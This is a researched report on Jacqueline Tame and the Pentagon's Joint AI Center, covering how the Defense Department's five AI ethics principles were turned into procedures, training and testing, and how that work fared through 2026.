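# Jacqueline Tame on putting the Pentagon's AI ethics principles into practice

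## Jacqueline Tame, the Joint AI Center and the five principles

Jacqueline Tame is a former US intelligence and defense official. She was the first chief performance officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the US Department of Defense set up in 2018 to speed its adoption of artificial intelligence, and later served as the center's acting deputy director. In February 2020 the Defense Department (which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) adopted five ethical principles for AI and assigned the JAIC to coordinate their use. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for the policies, processes, tests and training meant to put the principles into effect. Tame spoke publicly about this work a few times in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the department merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

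### The center and its powers

The idea of a central AI office came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outsiders from business, universities and nonprofits that advises the Defense Department's leaders. In October 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*, the board recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan founded the JAIC by memo on 27 June 2018. He placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and told it to supply the whole department with common standards, tools, shared data and expertise.

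Rivalry with China and Russia was the reason most often given for creating the center. A more mundane reason was the state of the department's data. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) that the department collected a great deal of surveillance data, did not keep all of it, and often held it in formats that machine learning could not easily use. The memo's first paragraph called for a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", probably in part because Google was then pulling out of Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze surveillance video. Google's employees had objected that the work could help aim lethal drone strikes. The memo made Maven the center's first major initiative.

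The JAIC had limited authority over the military services. The services had to coordinate with the chief information officer on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year, and they kept full authority over anything smaller. For comparison, Google's first Maven contract was worth $9 million. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the center's director (who shares a surname with the deputy secretary), told a Senate subcommittee that even on larger projects, the JAIC would not control how the services ran their work or spent their money (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). It would start to make sure that large projects used common tools, managed data well and followed rigorous testing methods. The center ran some projects itself, such as one to predict maintenance problems in H-60 helicopters, and supported others that the services ran.

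Congress and the JAIC's director asked the RAND Corporation to assess how ready the department was for AI. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) concluded that the center lacked the authority, resources and visibility to spread AI across the department, and that the department's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics for judging progress. Their summary appeared in January 2021, but the underlying report dates from 2019, so it describes the center in its first year or so. The center later shifted, under the label JAIC 2.0, from building AI products itself to helping other offices adopt AI. Its plans included contracts through which those offices could buy testing.

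### The five principles

In 2018 the Defense Secretary asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI, as Klare reported in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). The board took 15 months. According to its *AI Principles*, it held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, whose participants included retired four-star generals, arms control activists, human rights attorneys and prize-winning AI researchers. It received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested the principles in a classified session and in a tabletop exercise with realistic policy scenarios. The board issued its proposal on 31 October 2019, the day of a public meeting at Georgetown University.

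The board does not speak for the department, so its proposal was not binding until the department acted on it. On 24 February 2020, Deasy and Jack Shanahan told reporters at the Pentagon that the department had adopted five principles based on the board's text. The principles cover both combat and noncombat uses. The official wording is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The board's reasoning is in a longer supporting document, which is also the source of some of the examples below.

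The **responsible** principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI. For example, a commander who orders a unit to use software that picks out possible targets needs to know how the software behaves and where it tends to fail, and the operators need training on it. Without that knowledge and training, as the Defense Innovation Board argued, the decision to use the software would not be informed, and it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the result.

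**Equitable.** The department must take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The board gives the example of a service that trains a model on past promotion decisions. The model may reproduce old prejudices, so the service would have to check for them before relying on its rankings. The board avoided the word "fair" because the department wants an unfair advantage in its fights. It also considered some bias proper, such as weighting a targeting system heavily towards combatants and away from civilians.

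The **traceable** principle requires relevant staff to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", how engineers developed it and how it operates. The methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. For a model that flags vehicles in drone footage, an investigator should be able to find out which footage it was trained on, who labeled that footage, and which units have used the model and for what. The board suggested logs of each system's users and standard information sheets for datasets. It warned that small systems in the field may have little room to store such records.

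**Reliable.** Every AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A tool that predicts engine faults in one type of helicopter would need retesting before mechanics relied on it for another type, and after engineers updated it with new data.

**Governable.** Engineers must design AI that does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. For example, operators would need a way to stop a program defending a military network if it began to cut off friendly users. The board compared such safeguards to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit set limits. It did not demand that every AI system have a complete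 off switch, because some existing weapons cannot be called back after a certain point and it thought a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department.

The department changed the board's wording when it adopted the principles. It made most of the verbs firmer, replacing "should" with "will", but loosened some of the content by removing more pointed language. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the official text omits that word. The principle on bias no longer mentions harm to persons. The principle on control no longer refers to "escalatory" behavior, meaning actions that could widen a conflict, but only to unintended behavior. The department may have made these edits to make the principles simpler and more general.

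Both versions of the principles leave others to decide what counts as "appropriate" judgment or understanding for each system and mission, and neither sets test scores or deadlines. The board knew this and attached twelve recommendations, four of which gave work to the JAIC. The center was to propose official policies that would make the principles last, sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, legal and safety risk, assess how well offices were following the principles, and hold a yearly conference. The department gave it a broader and vaguer assignment. JAIC's *A Closer Look* describes the center as the "focal point for coordinating implementation", working through groups that gathered advice from the services and from technical experts. The JAIC's role in ethics was therefore much like its role in AI projects generally. It could convene people, advise them and offer them tools, but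 the services still ran their own programs.

### Tame's career and duties

Tame came to this job from intelligence oversight and management, and her public résumé lists no engineering posts. According to the Common Mission Project's *Jacqueline Tame*, she began at the Central Intelligence Agency, where she led analysts who studied possible futures to guide investment. She moved to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and then to the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she was at one point senior policy adviser to its chief performance officer and its deputy director.

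After ten years in the executive branch, she joined the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, where she monitored the Defense Intelligence Agency and led a 14-month review of its roles and missions. Some of the review's recommendations went into the 2019 defense authorization act, which also required the department to coordinate its AI work and helped to frame the JAIC's mandate. In late 2018 she returned to the Pentagon to help carry out reforms she had recommended as a staffer. She designed a way to assess the health and readiness of defense intelligence organizations, and oversaw the development of GAMECHANGER, an AI tool for searching the department's policies and legal authorities. According to the biography, which gives no measurements, the tool cut such searches from months to seconds.

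Tame's job as the JAIC's chief performance officer was to find out whether the center was achieving anything. She designed what her biography calls the department's first AI performance framework, which combined the duties that law and policy placed on the organization with the signs of success defined by its customers, the offices it served. The framework was supposed to let the center collect data on results in the same way each time. It looks like an answer to the gap that Tarraf and colleagues had found, a strategy without metrics, but the biography doesn't list the indicators or any findings.

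As acting deputy director, Tame ran the daily operations of a center with more than 200 people and a budget of $250 million. The Potomac Officers Club's *Jacqueline Tame* describes her as the JAIC's chief representative to the White House, Congress and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on the subject. Her duties included raising support for the center's programs and "ensuring sustained financial investment". So when she publicly described what the department lacked, she was also making the case for an office whose purpose was to supply it.

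Tame was responsible for the center's management, its measures of success and its dealings with the people who funded it, while others led ethics policy and testing. The notes to *Bringing AI to the Joint Force*, an episode of The Convergence podcast in which three JAIC officials took part, list Alka Patel as head of AI ethics policy and Jane Pinelis as chief of testing and evaluation for AI and machine learning. On the day the department adopted the principles, Jack Shanahan announced that he had hired someone to lead their implementation. MeriTalk identified that person as Patel, who came from the private sector. A JAIC spokesperson said the center's teams would write guidance on procurement, safeguards, risk and training. ExecutiveGov reported that Pinelis joined as the center's first chief of test and evaluation in January 2020, a month before the adoption, after nearly four years at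 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

After leaving the JAIC, Tame was a founding partner of the advisory firm Title 60 Strategies. Clarifai (2021), an AI company that sells to government agencies, announced in May of that year that she was also a senior adviser to the company. She was later vice president for innovation at Landus, an agricultural cooperative in Iowa, and then director of government affairs at the quantum computing company PsiQuantum. That is the most recent post that can be traced, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jacqueline Tame* is undated, so she may have moved on since.

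### The public record of Tame's views

The longest item is a 55-minute podcast conversation with Tame, Patel and Pinelis. The Convergence, which the US Army's Mad Scientist program produces, released it on 3 December 2020. The written notes list "key insights" from the interview without attributing them to individual speakers. Points that appear only in the notes belong to the three officials jointly, and quoting them as Tame's own opinion would be a mistake, particularly on ethics policy or testing, where a colleague was the specialist.

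The best evidence for Tame's own words is press coverage of a February 2021 conference held by the Northern Virginia chapter of AFCEA, a defense and intelligence technology association. Breaking Defense's *Culture, Not Tech, Is Obstacle To JADC2* (2021) quotes her at length. Nextgov's *Solving for DOD's AI education gap* (2021) covers the same event and gives one of the same remarks in slightly different words, so the substance of the remark is well supported but its exact phrasing is less certain. Because both reporters heard the same talk, the two articles don't show that she made the point twice. There is also press coverage from March 2021. In all of these reports, direct quotations are stronger evidence than a reporter's summary or headline.

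The remaining material contains little about her views. Clarifai's press release includes a short statement from Tame, but it is promotional and dates from after she left government. The biographies are useful for dates and duties, but they share so much wording that they amount to a single account, probably one she supplied herself, so their claims about her achievements call for caution. An archived JAIC page from January 2021 independently confirms her senior post, though it lists her as deputy director rather than acting deputy director.

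## Working processes and staff training

### Tame's diagnosis in February 2021

A year after adopting the principles, the department still lacked much of what it needed to use AI widely, Tame told the AFCEA conference. Her clearest example, in Nextgov's report of the talk, was how offices guard their data. The department had several thousand security classification guides, which set out what information is classified and at what level. Tame said these "basically ensure that people can say that they own data", which she called "antithetical to the idea that data is a strategic asset". This hinders AI because a model often needs more data than one office holds. For example, the Army and the Navy both fly versions of the H-60 helicopter, and a program that predicts faults in it would probably learn more from both services' maintenance records than from one service's alone.

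Tame also objected to the services' habit of building capabilities separately. According to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the same talk, she thought the habit came from older understandings of the threats the services faced. She said it "doesn't really work for AI" and "inhibits our ability to actually implement this at scale". She also said the department lacked "connective tissues" between the things its offices were researching and deploying.

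Tame said that after "two and a half years of assessment of our department's AI readiness", the center had realized that the "critical building blocks" for using AI across the force "are not there yet". AI readiness means having the data, infrastructure, staff, policies and contracts needed to use AI widely. She presented JAIC 2.0 as the center's response. The assessment had lasted for almost the center's whole existence, so Tame came close to admitting that the center had been building products the department was not yet ready to use. Neither Nextgov article gives figures from the assessment.

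According to the reporter's summary, Tame said much of the work under JAIC 2.0 was advocacy and education. The center could not order the services to share data or give up their own projects, so it had to persuade them. A commentary from RSIS (2020), a school of international studies in Singapore, had already called this gap between a broad mandate and limited authority the center's foremost challenge in applying the ethics principles. Tame also attributed part of the problem to how people were thinking. "We have to stop thinking about it in these limited stovepiped ways", she said. She wanted staff to consider tools such as predictive maintenance in every line of effort, along with what those tools would require of existing infrastructure.

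Even if a course convinces an officer that the department should share its data, the officer still has to obey the classification guide. Somebody has to rewrite the guides, and neither Nextgov article reports a plan from Tame for doing that.

Her colleagues described more concrete parts of JAIC 2.0. Pinelis said that poor data was one of the biggest obstacles to fielding AI, and that the center was preparing a contract through which other offices could have their data assessed. The center was also leading a working group with the intelligence agencies on how to collect and tag data, and on ontologies, which are agreed sets of terms for connecting datasets. Pinelis acknowledged that this work was at an early stage, saying "we don't necessarily have best practices yet".

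### The December 2020 podcast

Tame, Patel and Pinelis had discussed some of the same topics two months earlier on the Army's podcast. The points below come from the published notes, so this report attributes them to all three.

The notes in The Convergence divide the adoption of AI into two phases. In Phase I, AI takes over redundant and repetitive work. The three officials thought the technology was ready to begin on this, and that old processes and cultural barriers stood in the way. Phase II is the use of AI on the battlefield, which has further conditions:

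- people who are open-minded about what is possible and willing to accept risks
- better data and more modern information technology
- recruits with the right skills
- the necessary policies

The notes describe the obstacles to Phase II as "measurable" but include no measurements. They also don't explain which risks people should accept. This could mean the risk that a project fails and wastes money, which is easy to reconcile with the ethics principles, or the risk of fielding a half-tested system, which is hard to reconcile with them.

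The officials thought Phase II could redefine what it means for the services to operate jointly, and they compared the moment with the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, the last law to reorganize the department on that scale. According to the podcast's page, they argued that researchers spend too much on visual tricks that make an AI system mistake a panda for a toaster. They considered poor software patching and poisoned training data easier and more serious routes of attack. The page also criticizes the department for overlooking distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains.

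The emphasis on culture matches what Tame said under her own name in February, so it is reasonable to think she shared it. There is less reason to credit her with the remarks on security or ledgers.

### How a principle became a procedure

Patel and her small policy team did most of the work of turning the principles into procedures. When the department adopted the principles, its officials said that it would not field AI that failed to meet them, and admitted that they had not yet decided who would be responsible at each stage. Deasy promised more specific guidance on how to bring in data, build and test algorithms, and train operators to watch for unintended effects. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported that this guidance would come from an AI steering group that included the services and the combatant commands.

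As a first step to involve the rest of the department, Patel's team started a Responsible AI Subcommittee in March 2020, with about 50 people from all the department's major components. The subcommittee met twice that month, and then monthly through the year, to work on policy and governance.

The center next wrote the principles into the statement of work in its first request for proposals for a program on joint warfighting. A spokesman told FedScoop for *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* that the policy team would advise vendors on compliance throughout buying and development. The center did not publish the request and declined to share its guidance to contractors, so outsiders could not tell whether the clause required anything specific. Patel later said, in remarks Smith reported for MeriTalk, that the department also faces the difficulty of reconciling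 vendors' principles and processes with its own.

The procedures for developing a product are easiest to follow for the traceable principle, which requires methods and data sources that an auditor can examine. The center created a model card, a short standard document that records what a trained model is for and how its developers made it. Staff tried the card on Project Salus, which used AI to predict supply shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The center planned to make the card part of the normal workflow for every project after that. For the responsible and equitable principles, Patel said the center was focusing on whether its datasets were representative and on making staff aware of bias in data.

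JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*, published that January, shows how much remained to be done. After almost a year, the center could point to one completed document with one test case. It was still developing a harms analysis and a risk assessment that teams could use throughout a product's life. It was also looking for ways to build these tools, with checkpoints, into the Joint Common Foundation, its shared cloud platform for developing AI. This was sensible because developers are more likely to fill in a form that appears in software they already use than one they have to look for.

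Patel told FedScoop in September 2020 (*How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance*) that a tool might reveal bias in a model, or a poor fit between a model and its task, but she still wanted people to decide whether to go ahead. This made training very important.

### The Responsible AI Champions pilot

The center's main experiment in ethics training was the Responsible AI Champions pilot, which Patel led. It resembled a scheme that Microsoft had used to put its own AI governance into practice. Staff from different parts of the organization would study the principles together, then return to their usual jobs and advise their colleagues. The center also wanted them to be its "eyes and ears on the ground", spotting new uses for the principles and passing concerns upwards.

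Fifteen people took part, all from the JAIC, although early reports had described participants from across the department. MeriTalk reported that they included staff from human resources, acquisition, planning and budgeting, and the teams that ran AI projects. Pinelis was among the fifteen. Hypatia Project, a small outside firm, reported in its notice *Setting the Standard for AI Ethics at the JAIC* that its director of cybersecurity also took part, representing the Joint Common Foundation, and helped to write the training materials.

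The pilot lasted nine weeks and ended in early July 2020. Experts from several disciplines taught an initial training course and then weekly sessions, which combined presentations, case studies and small-group discussions. Participants considered how the principles applied to their own work. Such a course should include budget officers as well as engineers, because budget officers help decide whether a project has money for testing or for documenting its data.

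It is less clear what the participants produced. The JAIC describes the outcome as a "community" of advocates who were helping to define the principles in practical terms and would teach their peers. It refers to the pilot's "proven initial success", but the only evidence it offers is "very positive feedback" from the participants, who may have enjoyed the course without changing how they work. Its account reports no test of what they had learned, no count of the colleagues they went on to teach, and no project that changed because of the course. Tame's job was to measure the center's results, and the pilot would have been a natural place to try, but the published accounts of it do not mention her.

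Fifteen people were also very few for a department with nearly three million employees and service members. Jack Shanahan called training the department in AI "a journey of five to 10 years". Patel planned to run a Champions pilot in the wider department in spring 2021, and the center included some ethics training in an October 2020 course for acquisition and product managers. Later it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more general AI education, from short courses to a coding boot camp. Greg Allen, the center's head of strategy and policy, hoped to hand the materials to other defense institutions by 2023 and reach up to hundreds of thousands of people, according to ExecutiveGov's *JAIC Launches AI Educational Pilots for Defense Personnel*. That target was for AI education in general, so it gives little indication of how many people would study ethics.

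### The written guidance

In September 2020 the center expected to give employees across the department a detailed guide within six months. The guide was meant to give everyone from contracting officers to programmers a "shared vocabulary" and explain how the principles applied to anything from office software to lethal weapons. It was still not ready at the end of February 2021. Patel had argued that January that "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy". Her argument was reasonable, since people can easily ignore guidance they don't understand, but until the guide existed each office had to interpret the principles for itself.

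Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set new deadlines on 26 May 2021, after Tame had left the center. Her memorandum, Department of Defense (2021), restated the five principles and applied them to AI "of any scale", so projects below the JAIC's $15 million threshold had to follow them too. She added six tenets for carrying them out, covering governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the life of a product from purchase onwards, formal requirements, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce. She also wrote that the principles had to shape "organizational culture" as well as technology. Tame had made a similar argument about AI readiness in February, and Patel had been making much the same argument about ethics, but there is no evidence that the wording came from either of them.

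The memorandum gave the JAIC more to work with than the subcommittee had. Hicks told each service and many other offices, including those of the inspector general and the general counsel, to name a representative at the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent within 14 days. The representatives would form a Responsible AI Working Council, and the center would train them using the material from the Champions pilot. The council had to give Hicks a first version of a strategy after 90 days, in late August, and a final one after 150 days, in late October. In FedScoop's *Department of Defense AI ethics principles still lack implementation guidance* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned against expecting too much of any one document. "The DOD runs on process", he said, and for AI that would mean many policies, procedures and offices.

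The department's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, published practical guidance first. It had been testing ways to apply the principles in its prototype projects since March 2020. DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes its November 2021 guidelines, which took contractors through planning, development and deployment. In March 2022, Megan Lamberth, also of the Center for a New American Security, wrote in RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022) that responsible AI in the department was still at a "nascent stage". She expected shortages of talent and usable data, and slow purchasing, to persist. That May, Pinelis said the department was still finalizing its implementation plan, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022).

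The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway appeared in June 2022, about eight months after Hicks's last deadline and 16 months after the center's own original deadline. It kept her six tenets and assigned tasks under each to particular offices, which made it possible to identify which office was late with which task. But it was still a plan for administrators, and an engineer building a model would have found little in it to use.

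The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, was for that engineer. Tradewind's *RAI Toolkit*, the online version, has questions and instructions for each stage of a product's life. When defining requirements, for example, a team describes what the system must do in operational terms, including the full range of conditions it may meet. The team then turns those needs into functions, and the functions into technical specifications. It returns to the questions as the project goes on and can export its answers as a record for others to check. The principles alone provided no such record, though its value depends on how honestly the team answers. In December 2024 the CDAO added a version for generative AI.

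### What is still in use in 2026

The CDAO, the office responsible for the toolkit, reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DefenseScoop reported an exodus of the office's senior leaders and technical staff the same year. The departures may have included people who knew how to apply the guidance.

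Use of AI has spread far beyond what the JAIC managed. By June 2026, more than 1.6 million of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, according to the CDAO (2026). In the same announcement, the office said it was moving GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool whose development Tame had overseen, onto that platform. Much of this looks like Phase I as described in the 2020 podcast, with AI taking over routine work. The user count does not show how many of these people have had any training in the principles.

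The toolkit's current status is unclear. The CDAO's undated page *Responsible AI* described it as the means of putting the five principles into practice, and said the office did not develop or deploy AI that conflicted with them. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved its public resources to a new website. The announcement, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026), promised that existing operational programs would continue, but did not mention the toolkit or the principles. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were soon urging the office to publish more about its work, as the CDAO used to do.

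## Testing and evaluation

### Tame on testing and logistics

Testing and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. Tame made her main public remarks on testing in a Federal News Network interview published on 9 March 2021. She said that AI needs "an entirely different framework" for this than other technologies do, and that the center was building one with the department's testing leaders. She added that the work had exposed "some sort of gaps" in how the department bought data labeling and evaluation services. ExecutiveGov's summary the next day included the remark about gaps but omitted her stronger claim that AI needs a different framework.

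In labeling, people mark, for example, every truck in a set of images. Developers use the labels to train a model. Testers need labels too, because they can't score a model's answers without knowing the correct ones. An office that couldn't buy labeling would therefore struggle to test a model even if it had hired testers.

The interview does not include Tame's reasons for wanting a separate framework, but other sources suggest some. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warns that a model's performance can decline over time, so a single test before purchase is not enough. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that a model may behave unpredictably on data unlike its training data. Engineers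 can often work out from the design of an ordinary mechanical part how it will behave between two tested temperatures, but they have much less basis for predicting how a trained model will behave between tested conditions.

Tame expected AI to scale first in logistics and back-office work, where she said the technology was "actually pretty mature" and there was "an abundance of data". The center was working with US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies them. Both manage inventories and supply chains much as large companies do. A tool that helps one warehouse will often help others. She also thought the financial case was easy to see and that moving materiel offered the "biggest return on investment".

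But abundant data can still contain many errors. The center had built a tool that corrected codes in the helicopter maintenance records of the Army's 160th special operations aviation regiment. According to a press release that Federal News Network quoted, the tool had corrected more than 400,000 past entries. So even in a field that Tame considered mature, the data needed a lot of cleaning before it could be used for prediction.

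Logistics forecasts are also easier to test, though Tame did not mention this, because testers can compare a forecast of next month's orders with the orders that arrive. Maintenance predictions are harder to test, because if a mechanic replaces a part that a program predicted would fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Combat uses are harder still to test. Tame said it was "not easy" to bring AI to the tactical edge, meaning the units closest to the fighting. That would take a lot of data cleaning, and the center would also have to remove technical, policy and cultural barriers.

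### Turning ethics into measurements

Pinelis, the center's testing chief, had described a more basic problem in August 2020. Ethical requirements are "very qualitative", she said in Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team*, and her staff had to translate them into something "very quantifiable for each product". They had to repeat this work each time because an acceptable error rate for sorting invoices can't be used to set one for identifying targets. Pinelis did not expect the department to move far beyond making tedious work more efficient until it solved this problem. The department does not seem to have waited, since GAO lists an Army project that uses computer vision to improve targeting for a new class of combat vehicles. In the same audit, federal standards officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

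Staff at the center tested a model against preset requirements, then tested its fit with existing systems, how people worked with it, and how it performed in operation. Few of the center's programs were mature enough to go through all four kinds of test, Pinelis told FedScoop in 2020. For the early checks the center bought a test harness, which is software that runs a model on test data and scores the results. JAIC staff first used it on logistics projects. Vendors could submit a model, see its score and resubmit it. This saves time, but a vendor who resubmits repeatedly may end up fitting the model to the test.

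Tests can settle more about some of the five principles than others. The principle that AI must be reliable is the easiest to test because it requires defined uses. Testers can count how many engine faults a program misses on the helicopters it is meant for, though somebody still has to decide how many misses are acceptable.

Testers can also measure compliance with part of the equitable principle. For a model that ranks candidates for promotion, they can compare error rates between groups. People have to choose which groups and which errors to compare, and equalizing one error rate can widen the gap between groups in another.

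For the governable principle, testers can time how quickly operators shut a system down and count how often the shutdown fails, but they cannot list every unintended consequence in advance. Operators may also misjudge when to use a working switch. The Federation of American Scientists reports that test pilots in a Pentagon research program on autonomous air combat often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

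The traceable principle mostly produces records. An auditor can test them by picking one of a model's outputs and trying to trace it back to the model version and the training data. A successful trace shows that the records are good, but it doesn't show whether the model works well.

The "responsible" principle depends most on human judgment. An exam can test whether a commander knows how often a targeting program fails, but not whether using the program in a crowded town was an "appropriate" decision.

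### An example with 59 trials

Even for the principle of reliability, a good test result can mean less than it seems to. The following illustration does not come from Tame or her colleagues.

Suppose the department wants 95% confidence that a program for flagging vehicles in drone footage succeeds at least 95% of the time. Testers run it on randomly chosen clips and pass it only if it gets every clip right. If its true success rate were exactly 95%, its chance of getting all *n* clips right would be 0.95 to the power *n*. That is about 0.051 for 58 clips and 0.048 for 59. So testers need at least 59 clips to ensure that a program below the standard has less than a 5% chance of passing.

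Under the same rule, testers need 299 clips without a failure to show a 99% success rate, and 2,995 to show 99.9%. If they allow one failure, they need 93 clips even for the 95% standard.

These numbers assume that the clips are independent and come from the conditions in which units will use the program. Suppose all 59 show desert in daylight, but a tenth of real missions take place over snow, where the program always fails. The program could get a perfect score even though its true success rate is at most 90%, and testing it on another thousand desert clips would not reveal the problem.

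Random sampling from real missions helps, but it can still miss rare conditions. If snow makes up 2% of missions, there is about a 30% chance that 59 random clips include no snow, since 0.98 to the power 59 is about 0.30. To show a 95% success rate separately in each of five conditions, testers would need 59 clips of each, or 295 in total, and they would have to think of the five conditions beforehand. An enemy who wants to hide vehicles from the program will look for conditions they didn't test. Clips from the same flight also resemble each other, so 59 of them provide less evidence than 59 independent trials. Once engineers retrain the model, the test result applies only to the old version.

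### The testing contract

The center had started to address the buying gap before Tame's interview. On 11 February 2021 an Army contracting office, acting for the center, invited bids for a blanket purchase agreement worth up to about $249 million. This is a standing contract that lets government offices order services quickly from approved vendors. Nextgov reported that Pinelis told the AFCEA conference such contracts were one way to avoid the "valley of death" between prototype and regular use, where many new technologies fail. She said vendors and the troops who needed their technology lacked a connection, and "that connection is funding and that connection is a contract vehicle".

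The awards came almost a year later, in January 2022, after Tame had left. JAIC announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large ones. Under the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022), any federal agency can place orders of up to $15 million each, without a fee, until 26 January 2027. The services listed in a CDAO summary include test harnesses, tests of algorithms and whole systems, and the development and curation of datasets. The agreement therefore covers the evaluation services that Tame said were hard to buy, and the dataset work is similar to the data labeling.

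Ordering still takes some effort. An office has to describe the work, estimate its cost and research the market, and for any order above $3,500 the contracting officer must invite all the vendors to bid. The office also pays for the testing, and the agreement doesn't require it to buy any, so a program manager short of time or money might well skip it.

JAIC promised that the agreement would also establish metrics and standards for testing AI, which was a lot to expect from a contract. Unless someone in government decides on common measures, the 79 vendors working for different offices could easily produce results that nobody can compare.

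There is little sign that offices have used the agreement. In HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, the page *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* shows $0 spent when 65% of the ordering period had passed, which would be around spring 2025. The page for the companion data services contract, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) AI Data Readiness*, also shows $0.

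These zeros may be wrong. The database lists the testing agreement's ceiling as $15 million, which is actually the limit for one order, and it may also have failed to link orders to the agreement. A separate entry for one vendor, Scale AI, HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, gives the correct ceiling but also shows no spending. Yet the Federation of American Scientists notes that Scale AI began a pilot with the department in February 2024 to evaluate AI models. Either the department arranged that work another way or the database missed it. The zeros more likely reflect low use than database errors, but confirming this would require the department's own spending records. The CDAO was still advertising the agreement after the department began using its newer name in September 2025.

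### AI testing through 2026

The CDAO has kept much of the center's approach. Its *Testing and Evaluation* links to four frameworks that closely match the center's four kinds of test. They cover models, systems, the people who use them, and operations. *Testing and Evaluation* also suggests questions for teams, such as whether their metrics suit the task and whether they can monitor a system after fielding it, but it lets teams decide what results count as passing.

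CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) warns teams that they will almost certainly split their data badly between training and testing at first, and that their starting metrics will turn out to be wrong. It advises them to save some data for later. These problems make it difficult to write a test into a contract at the start and never revise it.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports on them independently of the programs that develop them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of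 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons.

Some of the posts have since returned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed. Drawing on GAO's findings, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that by August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, and two senior Democrats in Congress were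 demanding an explanation.

These findings concern weapons in general, so they do not show how many AI systems have escaped scrutiny. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, linked the cuts to AI. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said they signaled faster adoption without the rigorous processes that had existed since the 1980s. The *2025 Annual Report* of the testing office, DOT&E, called for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure for AI and other new technologies.

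The buying problem Tame described has also lasted. For its April 2026 audit, GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department. Officials at every agency it interviewed had trouble working out how to test AI before and after buying it, though the sample is too small to represent all federal AI purchases. Project Maven is the clearest defense example. The department first funded it without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They added performance metrics to later contracts and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

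Other offices may not benefit from what Maven's staff learned. GAO found that the department had no policy requiring officials to record lessons from AI purchases, and the department agreed to GAO's recommendation to adopt one. In its 2022 responsible AI plan, the department had also promised a toolkit for buyers, with standard contract clauses on testing and monitoring. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

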